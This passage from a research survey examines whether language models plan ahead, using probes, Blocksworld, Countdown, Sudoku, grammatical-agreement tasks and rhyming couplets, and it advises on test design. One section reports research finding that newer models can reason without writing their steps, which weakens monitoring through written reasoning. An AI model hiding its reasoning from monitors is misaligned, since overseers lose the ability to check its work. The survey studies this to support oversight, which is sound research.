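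Probes can test for more specific information. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) let models write out their reasoning and trained probes on the activations at each token to predict the coming tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. The study covered 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on those tasks for the study.

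One task, Parity, asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. While the trained model was counting, the probe predicted the answer no better than chance. Its accuracy exceeded 90% only once the model had counted the last digit. In another task, the model had to decide whether two nodes lay on the same cycle of a graph, and the probe could detect the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle. On easier questions, such as those about common knowledge, the probes found some signal at the start. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret this signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than a worked-out plan.

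These results describe what models do when they can write, so they don't establish a limit on lookahead. A model that is about to count the digits in text doesn't need to count them internally first. For Parity and the cycle task, though, the models also scored near chance when they had to answer directly, so the missing signal probably does reflect a missing ability. A probe can also fail to find information that is there. The three measures can't be converted into one another because arm length measures what a model can compute when it has to, mutual information measures how its computation on the prompt relates to later output, and probes measure what information is readable at a given moment.

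### Models released after GPT-5.4

Xu and colleagues infer that models may have to write out complex reasoning, which would support monitoring models by reading it. More recent evidence suggests that the limit they found provides a poor safety margin. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

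AISI measured unwritten reasoning with mathematics problems, rated by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any steps, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. These minutes don't translate into steps on a star graph, since a problem can take a student a long time without requiring a long chain of dependent steps. Still, the increase is large and came within months of the GPT-5.4 result.

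OpenAI's own research suggests that the trend will continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) reports that models whose pretraining makes them better at predicting text also reason better without written steps. Some architecture changes also improve this kind of reasoning. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored, but still expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

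Architecture matters particularly for the star-graph test, because the search repeats the same lookup and extra internal passes could let a model repeat it more times. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models so that they can compute for longer before writing each token. The commentary *astra is hard to monitor* calls the technique recurrent depth and reports OpenAI's position that it did not cause Astra's loss of monitorability. Even if OpenAI is right about that, the limit of seven steps may not hold for such models.

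## Using Blocksworld and number puzzles

A star graph has only one difficult choice, but most planning problems have several that affect one another. The standard example is Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. According to Slaney and Thiébaux's page *Blocks World*, AI planning researchers have used it far more than any other example since the 1960s. It tests lookahead well only if the designer chooses the problems carefully, because a simple routine solves every Blocksworld problem.

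### The rules and the checker

A Blocksworld problem gives an initial arrangement of lettered blocks on a table and a goal, such as "A on B and B on C". *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the four legal actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, and stack it on another block. The solver can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top.

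A program checks a plan by simulating its actions one by one. The plan fails if an action breaks a rule or if the final arrangement doesn't meet the whole goal. This check accepts every valid plan, however long. If the task is to find a shortest plan, the program must also compare the plan's length with the minimum possible.

### The Sussman anomaly

In the best-known Blocksworld problem, the Sussman anomaly, C stands on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

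1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A solver that completes one part of the goal before considering the other has to undo some of its work. If it starts with "A on B", it clears C away and stacks A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B. If it starts with "B on C", it has to take B off again to reach A. Either way, the plan takes ten actions.

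Once C is on the table, the solver can pick up either A or B, and picking up A would complete part of the goal sooner. The third action therefore shows whether the solver has the order right.

Solving the anomaly does not require much lookahead, though. A solver that always builds towers from the bottom will pick up B, because B belongs under A. Gupta and Nau (1992) show in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that a simple rule of this kind solves the anomaly in the fewest moves. The puzzle is also famous enough that a language model may have memorised the solution.

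### Valid plans that need no lookahead

The same idea gives a routine that solves every solvable Blocksworld problem. The routine puts all the misplaced blocks on the table, then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. A block is misplaced if it, or any block beneath it, has to end up somewhere else.

The resulting plans are at most twice as long as the shortest possible plan. Suppose u blocks are misplaced, and count moving a block as one move (two actions in the version above). Every misplaced block has to move at least once, so the shortest plan has at least u moves. The routine moves each of them at most twice, so its plan has at most 2u moves.

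In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux tested several fast methods on large problems and found average plan lengths well below this bound of twice the optimum. On random problems with up to 100 blocks, plans from the unstack-and-rebuild routine are about 22% longer than the shortest ones. The routine finds the shortest plan for the Sussman anomaly.

A valid plan is therefore no evidence of lookahead, and a nearly optimal one is weak evidence. Finding a shortest plan can be much harder. Gupta and Nau prove that it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. The difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks, in which blocks are in each other's way. For example, suppose A is on C, B is on D, and the goal is to swap A and B. Neither can move directly to its final place, so one has to be moved to the table first.

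Without deadlocks, a solver can find a shortest plan by moving blocks to their final places whenever possible. Even a deadlock doesn't always require lookahead. In the swap, moving either A or B to the table works equally well.

### Selecting problems in which the first move matters

Lookahead becomes useful when deadlocks overlap and the solver has to choose which block to move out of the way. Here is a small example, with each tower written from top to bottom:

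- **Start:** A-D-E, B-F, C-G
- **Goal:** A-F-G, B-D, C-E

Five blocks are misplaced (A, B, C, D and F), and none of them can go straight to its final place. The solver has to start by moving A, B or C out of the way.

| Block moved to the table first | Fewest moves in total |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B | 7 |
| C | 7 |

Once A is on the table, D can move there too. B can then go onto D and C onto E, which allows F to go onto G and finally A onto F. If B goes to the table first, A still can't go to its final place, because F has to be on G first and C is in the way. A second block then has to be placed on the table temporarily too. The unstack-and-rebuild routine takes eight moves and gives no reason to start with A.

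A designer can find such problems automatically:

1. Generate random pairs of start and goal arrangements. Slaney and Thiébaux offer a program, BWSTATES, that draws arrangements with equal probability.
2. Compute the length of the shortest plan. Their program BWOPT can do this for up to about 150 blocks.
3. Discard any problem in which a block can go straight to its final place, because the simple rule would find a good first move.
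4. Try each possible first move and compute the shortest plan from there. Keep the problem only if all the shortest plans start by moving the same block.
5. Test simple rules on the remaining problems, and balance the set until none of them beats guessing.

The last step matters even in the small example, where A is on the tallest tower, because a model that always unstacks the tallest tower would be right without any search. Adding one block under F and another under G makes the three towers equally tall, and neither added block ever has to move.

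Another rule is to choose the block whose removal breaks the most deadlocks. It works in the example, because A is in two deadlocks and B and C are in one each. Gupta and Nau give a larger problem in which it fails. One first move breaks three deadlocks and the alternatives break two. But plans that include that move take at least 16 moves, while the shortest plan takes 15.

The prompt has to ask for a shortest plan, since otherwise a longer one is also correct. As with star graphs, the cleanest test is to ask only for the first action. Asking for a full plan lets the model do some of its working in writing, because it can read the first nine actions when it writes the tenth.

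### PlanBench and later scores

Most published Blocksworld scores come from tests that accept any valid plan. The best known is PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes PlanBench's Blocksworld set as 600 problems with three to five blocks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, and another version uses random strings.

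The disguised versions test whether a model can apply the rules without familiar words to guide it. They don't test lookahead, because the unstack-and-rebuild routine works just as well whatever names are used.

Early language models did badly on PlanBench, especially when the names were disguised. Models that reason in writing have since done better. *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that a reasoning model scored up to 97.3% on the random-string version when the prompt explained what each action does and why.

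*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, with 5 to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each of 45 problems, and a program checked the plans, accepting any valid one. The table also includes Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| Solver | Written reasoning before the plan | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
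|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 34 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 3 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | not applicable | 29 | 29 |

The high scores show that models can carry out very long plans without breaking the rules, but they are not evidence of lookahead. Corrêa and colleagues report that, in its written reasoning, Gemini often puts all the blocks on the table and rebuilds from there. Gemini 3.1 Pro also regularly recognised Blocksworld behind the random strings, so the disguise did not stop it from using a familiar routine.

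*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also measured plan length and found that Gemini's plans were close to optimal. However, the model did much of the search in text. It listed the blocks above each block it needed and dealt with them one by one, and its written reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The paper does not establish whether internal representations also help, because that would require access to the activations.

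GPT-4.1's score is the closest in the table to a result without written reasoning, since the prompt asked for only the plan. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its score is weak evidence about newer models. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down is growing exponentially.

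The scoring method can also affect the results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 33.3% for GPT-5.4 and 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash on Mystery Blocksworld. Another language model scored each plan by comparing it with a reference answer. When that model scored the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the results differed by up to six percentage points. A program that simulates each plan would give the same result every time.

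### Reading later moves from the activations

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, looked for evidence of lookahead inside two small models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. They fine-tuned both on shortest plans of two, four or six actions. The models filled in one block colour per action and always received the correct earlier actions. Every test problem had only one shortest plan. On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six actions, the models got 61% and 63% of plans entirely right.

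Men and colleagues then trained probes on 400 of the plans that the models had completed correctly. At the first action, a probe could predict the colour in the sixth action with an accuracy of 0.51. Accuracy rose as the sixth action came nearer. The researchers conclude that the models represent some of their later decisions in advance.

The probe's accuracy of 0.51 should be compared with a higher baseline than the 17% expected from guessing among six colours. The sixth blank names what the last block lands on, and the goal in the prompt limits the possibilities. For instance, if the goal has two blocks with another block on top, and the last move completes one of these pairs, picking one of the two lower blocks at random is right half the time. A probe could learn to narrow the options this way from activations that represent the goal but not a plan. Luck may also have raised the figure,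 because Men and colleagues report the highest accuracy they found, and the probe's test set had only about 80 plans.

A better test would use pairs of problems with the same goal but different starting arrangements, chosen so that the last move differs. A probe that used only the goal would make the same prediction for both.

Men and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to the colours in all earlier actions, then restored it one action at a time. Restoring attention to the second action raised the probability of the correct sixth action by 0.24. They take this as causal evidence of lookahead, but a model that chooses one action at a time would also need to read earlier actions to know where the blocks are. The experiment shows that the model uses its record of past actions, but not that it had already chosen the sixth action when it wrote the second.

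### Two planning abilities

A model can fail at Blocksworld because it breaks the rules or because it can't predict where its moves lead. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) found evidence that following the rules and predicting the results of moves are separate abilities. The paper tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on ACPBench Hard, a benchmark with eight types of planning question and 130 questions of each type. The models answered directly, wrote out their reasoning first, or had files in which they could record their search.

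The researchers then compared statistical models of the right and wrong answers. The one they preferred gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.9 and 0.2, the model has only an 18% chance of answering correctly.

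Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities, operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers questions such as which actions are legal now and what an action changes. Structural enumeration covers which situations the solver can reach and which facts are landmarks, facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the Sussman anomaly, one landmark is that A has nothing on top of it.

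Operational reasoning improved with model size and written reasoning, while structural enumeration barely changed. A rising planning score may therefore mean only that a model makes fewer illegal moves. Structural enumeration is closer to lookahead, but it is harder than planning in one respect, because a model has to rule out every route to show that a situation is unreachable, while a planner needs to find only one.

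The evidence for two abilities is reasonable but not overwhelming. The two-ability model predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a one-ability model. The largest language models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the plateau in structural enumeration may not extend to leading models.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own judgements were right only 50% of the time. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from failing to use information already in their activations.

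### Countdown, Sudoku and satisfiability

Number and logic puzzles are easier to generate than natural text, and a program can check the answers. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* uses two, Countdown and satisfiability, on the grounds that a model has to work out the full solution before it writes the first token. A model would have to do this to be right every time, but it can often get the first token right with a partial heuristic.

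Suppose the solver of a Countdown puzzle has to reach 13 from 2, 3 and 7, using each number once. The only solution starts with 2 × 3 = 6 and then adds 7. A model that tries to get as close to 13 as possible on the first step would start with 2 × 7 = 14, from which it can't reach 13 with the remaining 3. The solver therefore has to consider what it can reach with the remaining numbers when choosing the first step.

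The heuristic of getting close to the target will still work on many other problems, so the designer should measure its score and include enough problems on which it fails. Scoring only the first token is also a poor measure. In the example, both "2 × 3" and "3 × 2" are correct, so a first number chosen at random is correct two times in three. If only addition, multiplication, subtraction of the smaller number and exact division are allowed, there are nine possible first calculations, and one chosen at random is correct only 11% of the time.

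In a 4 × 4 Sudoku, each row, column and 2 × 2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4. Noci and colleagues give an example in which the first empty cell's own row, column and box allow either a 1 or a 3. The next empty cell can hold only a 3, so the first must be a 1. A model that writes the cells in order has to work out the later cell before writing the earlier one.

Many first cells don't require this, because their own row, column and box leave only one digit. The designer should select puzzles that leave at least two candidates for the first cell. With two candidates, a model that checks only those constraints and then guesses is right 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four digits. Accuracy averaged over all the cells would be misleading, as it is for the nodes of a star-graph path.

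**Satisfiability.** Suppose the solver has to make this formula true:

(p or q) and (p or not q) and (not p or r) and (not p or s) and (not p or t)

A model might set p to false because "not p" appears three times and "p" only twice. This satisfies the last three conditions, but the first two then require q to be both true and false. The correct first value is true, and finding it requires working out how each choice constrains q.

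Counting how often a variable appears with and without "not" is nevertheless a useful heuristic. Suppose a generator picks a hidden solution and then adds random three-variable conditions that the solution satisfies. Any three variables allow eight ways to place the "nots", and the hidden solution satisfies seven of them. In four of those seven, a given variable appears in the form that is true in the hidden solution. If the variable appears in 13 conditions, choosing the value that makes most of its appearances true gives its hidden value about 70% of the time.

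| Task | What the first step has to anticipate | Partial heuristic | Score of the heuristic | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, seven-block example | which block's removal lets the others go straight to their places | unstack any tower that has a misplaced block on top | 33% | 33% |
| Countdown, example above | what the remaining numbers can still reach | get as close to the target as possible | 0% here, higher on other problems | 11% |
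| Sudoku, two candidates left | the digit in a later cell | pick any digit that the row, column and box allow | 50% | 25% |
| Satisfiability, 13 conditions per variable | whether the other variables can still satisfy the formula | follow the majority | about 70% | 50% |

Scores on different puzzles are not directly comparable, because the puzzles differ in how many answers are acceptable and how well a heuristic can do. For example, models with ordinary next-token training did much better on Countdown than on satisfiability, but this doesn't show that they looked further ahead on Countdown.

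One remedy is to calculate the skill score relative to the best known heuristic instead of chance. If a model gets the first variable right 80% of the time, its skill is 0.6 relative to a coin toss but only 0.33 relative to the majority rule. Even the lower score could come from a better heuristic the designer has not thought of, so problems on which the known heuristics fail are worth scoring separately.

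## Testing short sentences in which an early word depends on a later one

Grammar can make a word depend on the one after it. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if the noun after it will be "accountant", but it has to write the article first. The model only has to look one word ahead, which is about the shortest lookahead a natural sentence can require.

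### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of such sentences and tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on them.

| Task | Example | Next word | Later word | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 353 "a", 105 "an" |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | 223 "el", 188 "la" |

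Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the descriptions for the first and third sets, and the researchers rewrote those that were too vague. A program generated the is/are set from pairs of numbers between 1 and 9 and a list of ten animals. There are 36 such pairs and 360 items, so each pair probably appears once with each animal, in which case 80 items need "is".

The models often wrote something other than an article when given only a description, so each a/an prompt starts with a solved example, such as a sentence ending in "is a therapist". This example may also make the model more likely to write "a". A designer can control for this by running every item twice, once after an "a" example and once after an "an" example.

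On the a/an task, a model may also have planned a different noun that fits the description, such as "bookkeeper". The is/are task avoids this because the subtraction has only one answer.

### Scoring each class separately

Suppose a test has 80 items that need "a" and 20 that need "an". A model that always writes "a" gets 80% of the items right. A second model that gets 64 of the "a" items and 16 of the "an" items right also scores 80%, but only the second model can choose between the articles. Recall, the share of items in one class that a model gets right, distinguishes the two. The first model's recall is 100% for "a" and 0% for "an", while the second model's is 80% for both. Recall is needed for both articles because a model that always wrote "an" would have perfect recall for "an".

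Hanna and Ameisen's own set is nearly as uneven as this example. Always writing "a" would score 77%, so they report recall for each class. Every model recalled more than 80% of the "a" items and did well on "are", so the models differ on the rarer forms.

| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | none, the models always wrote "a" | failed |
| 4 billion | partial | just below chance |
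| 8 billion | partial, but higher | perfect |
| 14 billion | above 80% | perfect |

In Spanish, recall of "la" also rose with model size but never exceeded 60%. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may be weak in languages other than English and Chinese.

These models were all instruction-tuned. The base versions were slightly better at "an" but never reached high recall of "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the a/an sentences resemble ordinary text and the is/are sentences involve arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. A model can therefore look ahead on one agreement task but not on another.

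### Knowing the later word but missing the agreement

A small model might write "a" because it can't work out that the description fits an accountant. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article and let the model write the noun. After the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters wrote the intended noun over 80% of the time, and smaller ones did moderately well. But the correct article makes the noun easier to guess, since "an" excludes "bookkeeper". After the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30–40% of the time.

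The is/are results are more conclusive. Every model gave the correct number after the correct verb. The smaller models also did so almost every time after the wrong verb, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were much less accurate after the wrong verb. When the researchers supplied "is", these models tended to write "1" whatever the correct number was, apparently because they were more sensitive to agreement.

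### Switching the planned word off and on

High recall doesn't show how a model gets the agreement right, so Hanna and Ameisen looked for sparse features that represent the later word. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and passed one of two tests. Either it made the planned word or its beginning more likely, or the planned word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, features for "accountant" activated other features that promoted "an".

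They then set the planning features to zero on items that a model got right, and multiplied them by five on items it got wrong. On "an" items, zeroing the features made the correct article less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither intervention had much effect on "a" items, which makes sense if a model writes "a" unless something points to "an". In that case, correct "a" answers are almost no evidence of lookahead.

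Changing any features might disturb the network enough to alter its output. As a control, the researchers repeated the interventions for each item on the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position as the planning features. Switching these random features off occasionally did some harm, but amplifying them did not help.

The "accountant" feature might also promote "an" directly. A network scores each possible next word by comparing its final activations with a stored vector for that word. If the vector for "an" resembled the "accountant" feature, amplifying the feature would raise the score of "an" without any intermediate step. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others. With the others frozen, switching the planning features off did less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article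 as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, such as those that promote "an".

The planning features also help explain why mid-sized models fail. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer active planning features when they got an "an" item wrong than when they got one right. They could usually name the noun once they had the article, but on the items they got wrong, they had not represented it strongly enough beforehand to choose "an". The smallest models seldom had any active planning features. The same was largely true of all the models on the Spanish task, where the interventions had little effect.

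### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

"An accountant" is a common phrase, so a model might treat it as a single long word. Writing "an" would then be like writing that word's first syllable, rather than choosing an article to fit a planned noun.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible. This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because "there is 1" is also a common phrase. In a more persuasive experiment, they amplified the a/an planning features while the models were continuing children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If the noun and article formed one unit, they should have appeared together more often.

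Hanna and Ameisen also tested Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". The measure word depends on the noun that follows. In ten sentences, they replaced the planning features for one noun with those from another sentence. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Freezing the other features cut the effect by about half, so part of the effect was direct. They suggest that some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

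A designer can also put other words between the two. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019), a study of models that read text letter by letter, tested whether they matched German articles to the gender of nouns. For comparison, it used a simple rule that picks the article most often found before the phrase in the training text. When the noun came directly after the article, the rule did about as well as the model. In a similar test of grammatical case, the rule fell to chance as soon as other words came between. Separating the words would also work for a lookahead test in German, provided that the adjective's ending doesn't reveal the gender. It doesn't work for "a" and "an", which depend only on the next word, so adding an adjective can change the article, as when "an accountant" becomes "a careful accountant".

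### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same dependence without sparse features, on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that begin with a vowel with similar nouns that begin with a consonant, such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". For each noun they used 13 questions to compute a steering vector and five others to test it. They also wrote seven neutral questions for each pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either noun could answer.

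They added the vector at a single position near the end of the question. For instance, if the question was about an eye, they steered towards "heart". In all 23 models, the target noun became more common, and the article shifted to match it before the model had written the noun. The effect was partial, since the steered models gave the target noun less often than they did when the question was about it.

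Maar and colleagues conclude that models with only 1 billion parameters can plan, while Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models of about that size always wrote "a". The difference probably comes from how they tested the models. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in how often a model wrote each article, which is easier to achieve than high recall. Their prompts also included one solved example with "a" and one with "an", and they kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer.

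The experiment is good evidence that the article depends on the noun that follows it, but weaker evidence that the model has already chosen that noun by the end of the question. As with the steered couplets, the vector may have changed the model's record of the prompt, here the question's topic, rather than a plan.

Maar and colleagues also ran a small is/are experiment on Gemma3 27B, with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there". A model could plan "3" and choose "are" to fit it, or it could improvise, for example by writing "is" whenever the two numbers are consecutive, without representing "1".

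| Correct answer | Steered towards | Wrote the target verb | Wrote the target number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0% |

On the question about keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers inserted "is" instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have affected the number other than through the verb, which suggests that it changed a plan.

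The evidence is weak, though, because each answer had only ten test questions. If the question about keys was one of them, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%. In the other direction, steering changed the verb in more than half of cases but never produced the target number, which fits improvisation better.

### Why a decodable word is weak evidence of a plan

Much of the other research on lookahead relies on reading future words from activations. This is not enough to show planning, because later tokens can be predictable even when no earlier token depends on them, as in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6.

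The sentence about the accountant raises the same problem. The words "financial records" suggest "accountant", so a probe might find that noun at the word "is" even in a model that always writes "a". Hanna and Ameisen found some planning features in models that performed poorly. Finding the noun is evidence of lookahead only if the noun affects whether the model writes "a" or "an".

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how well they could predict later tokens from the activations at one position and layer of GPT-J-6B. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the activations at "in" into a second run with an unrelated prompt and checked whether that run also produced "New York City". The method worked best when they trained the second prompt to bring out information about later tokens. It then predicted the token after next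 with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a rule based on word-pair frequencies.

Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and colleagues don't call this planning. The second run also receives the tokens written so far, so it already has "New" when it predicts "York". A stricter baseline would use the same trained prompt with activations copied from an unrelated text. The method also worked best on predictable text, with 95% accuracy when GPT-J was at least 90% confident of its next token and 26% when its confidence was below 30%.

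Decoding is more useful when combined with an intervention. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) first reports a direction in the activations, related to a word's initial sound, that causally affects the choice between "a" and "an". It then uses a Future Lens map to test whether the noun can be predicted from the activations at the position where the model chooses the article.

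When a later word can be decoded from a model's earlier activations, the model may have computed that information to help with later tokens (pre-caching), or the information may only be a by-product of predicting the next token (breadcrumbs). To measure the difference on ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and compared their loss (lower is better).

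| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| No training signal from later positions to earlier ones | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model. The reduction was 94% as large in the second version, whose training did not reward preparing for later tokens. Most of the useful information was therefore a by-product of predicting the next token. But the texts were only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range preparation.

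This result is compatible with lookahead in the agreement tasks. At the word "is", representing "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, "an". A model with no incentive to prepare for later tokens could still learn to represent the noun there, and that representation would then be available when the model had to predict the noun. The evidence for breadcrumbs in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* is compatible with lookahead for the same reason.

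In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict properties of a model's whole response from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, and the answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, predicted and actual length had a rank correlation of 0.85. Dong and colleagues count any such prediction that beats a baseline as planning.

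If a model can reply in French or English, a probe that detects the language can distinguish "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" without any information about a later choice. To exclude this shortcut, Dong and colleagues asked for an explanation before the answer, so that the first token wouldn't reveal the answer. But the prompt may still provide a shortcut. A request for an essay leads to a longer response than a request for a date, so a probe could learn to predict length from activations that represent only the request. Dong and colleagues left causal tests to future work.

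In the animal task, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe could predict the animal from the activations at the last position of the prompt, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.6–0.7 for Llama-3-8B. They then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the second animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

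The last position of the prompt therefore did not usually determine the animal, although a probe could read the animal there. The experiment does not show whether the model stored a plan at other positions, which still contained the original story. But the sentences give little sign of a plan. For example, in "a small, curious fox", the words before "fox" would suit many other animals.

*ParaScopes* (2025) takes the opposite view and defines planning as the presence of decodable information about text the model has not yet written. This definition makes no claim about the mechanism and is reasonable for monitoring, where a correct forecast is useful whatever produced it. It is too weak for judging a lookahead task, because a model that fails the task can still meet the definition.

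### Controls for a probing result

Before treating a successful probe as evidence of lookahead, a designer should take these steps:

1. Train the same kind of probe on the words of the prompt alone. If it does equally well, the prompt already gave the information away.
2. Choose a property that the next token doesn't reveal, and compare the probe with a rule that uses only the next token.
3. Make sure that the probe can't do the task itself. In their synthetic task, Wu and colleagues probed for sin(10x), which has almost no linear relation to the input x, so a linear probe could not have computed it from x.
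4. Choose the layer and the size of the probe on separate data, then test it on material from another source. When Dong and colleagues did this, the correlation for response length fell from 0.85 to 0.64.
5. Report recall for each class, since a probe can also score well by always predicting the most common one.
6. Compare items that the model gets right with items it gets wrong. If the probe finds "accountant" equally well before "a" and before "an", the model may not be using that information to choose the article.
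7. Change the activations and check both the later word and the earlier word that depends on it, with a random change of the same size as a control. This step is essential, as Ma and Rui's results on rhymes show.

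## Testing rhyming couplets

In the agreement tasks, the model's early choice depends on a word it has not yet written, but in a couplet, the first line already contains the sound that the second line must end on. A model that improvises can look back at that sound when it reaches the last word, so a correct rhyme is not evidence of lookahead. An internal record of the rhyme sound is not evidence either, because a model that looks back also needs one. An experiment has to find backward planning, in which an ending chosen early shapes the words before it.

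### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues looked for sparse features that were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku after it had read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" but before it wrote the second line. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, the token between the two lines. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, and the model wrote "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

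The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is the experiment's best evidence of planning. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so a record of the sound alone could not have distinguished them. The words before the ending also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", and each phrase suits the noun that follows it. Choosing the last word only at the end would not explain this change. However, the model may have represented rabbits because it had read about a carrot, in which case suppressing the features removed a subject instead of a plan. The "green" result partly answers this objection, because nothing in the first line suggests green.

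Lindsey and colleagues also tried the intervention at other tokens of the prompt, and it affected the ending only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a word's feature made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026), who stress-tested the result on small open models in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that they gave no figure for the strength of the intervention. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the original experiment, because neither the model nor the tool that extracted its features is public.

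### Building and scoring a set of couplets

Maar and colleagues built a dataset that works with any open model. They chose ten rhyme families, groups of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, 1,050 in total. They used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, or 1,000 per family. They steered the models from one rhyme family to another across 20 pairs, with each family serving twice as the original rhyme and twice as the target.

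The training lines need a variety of last words. If most of the "-ight" lines ended in "night", the steering vector would partly represent that word, or darkness in general, instead of the sound. When one word dominated a rhyme family, Maar and colleagues replaced that family's lines with five lines for each of 17 words. They found that balanced data gave better steering vectors.

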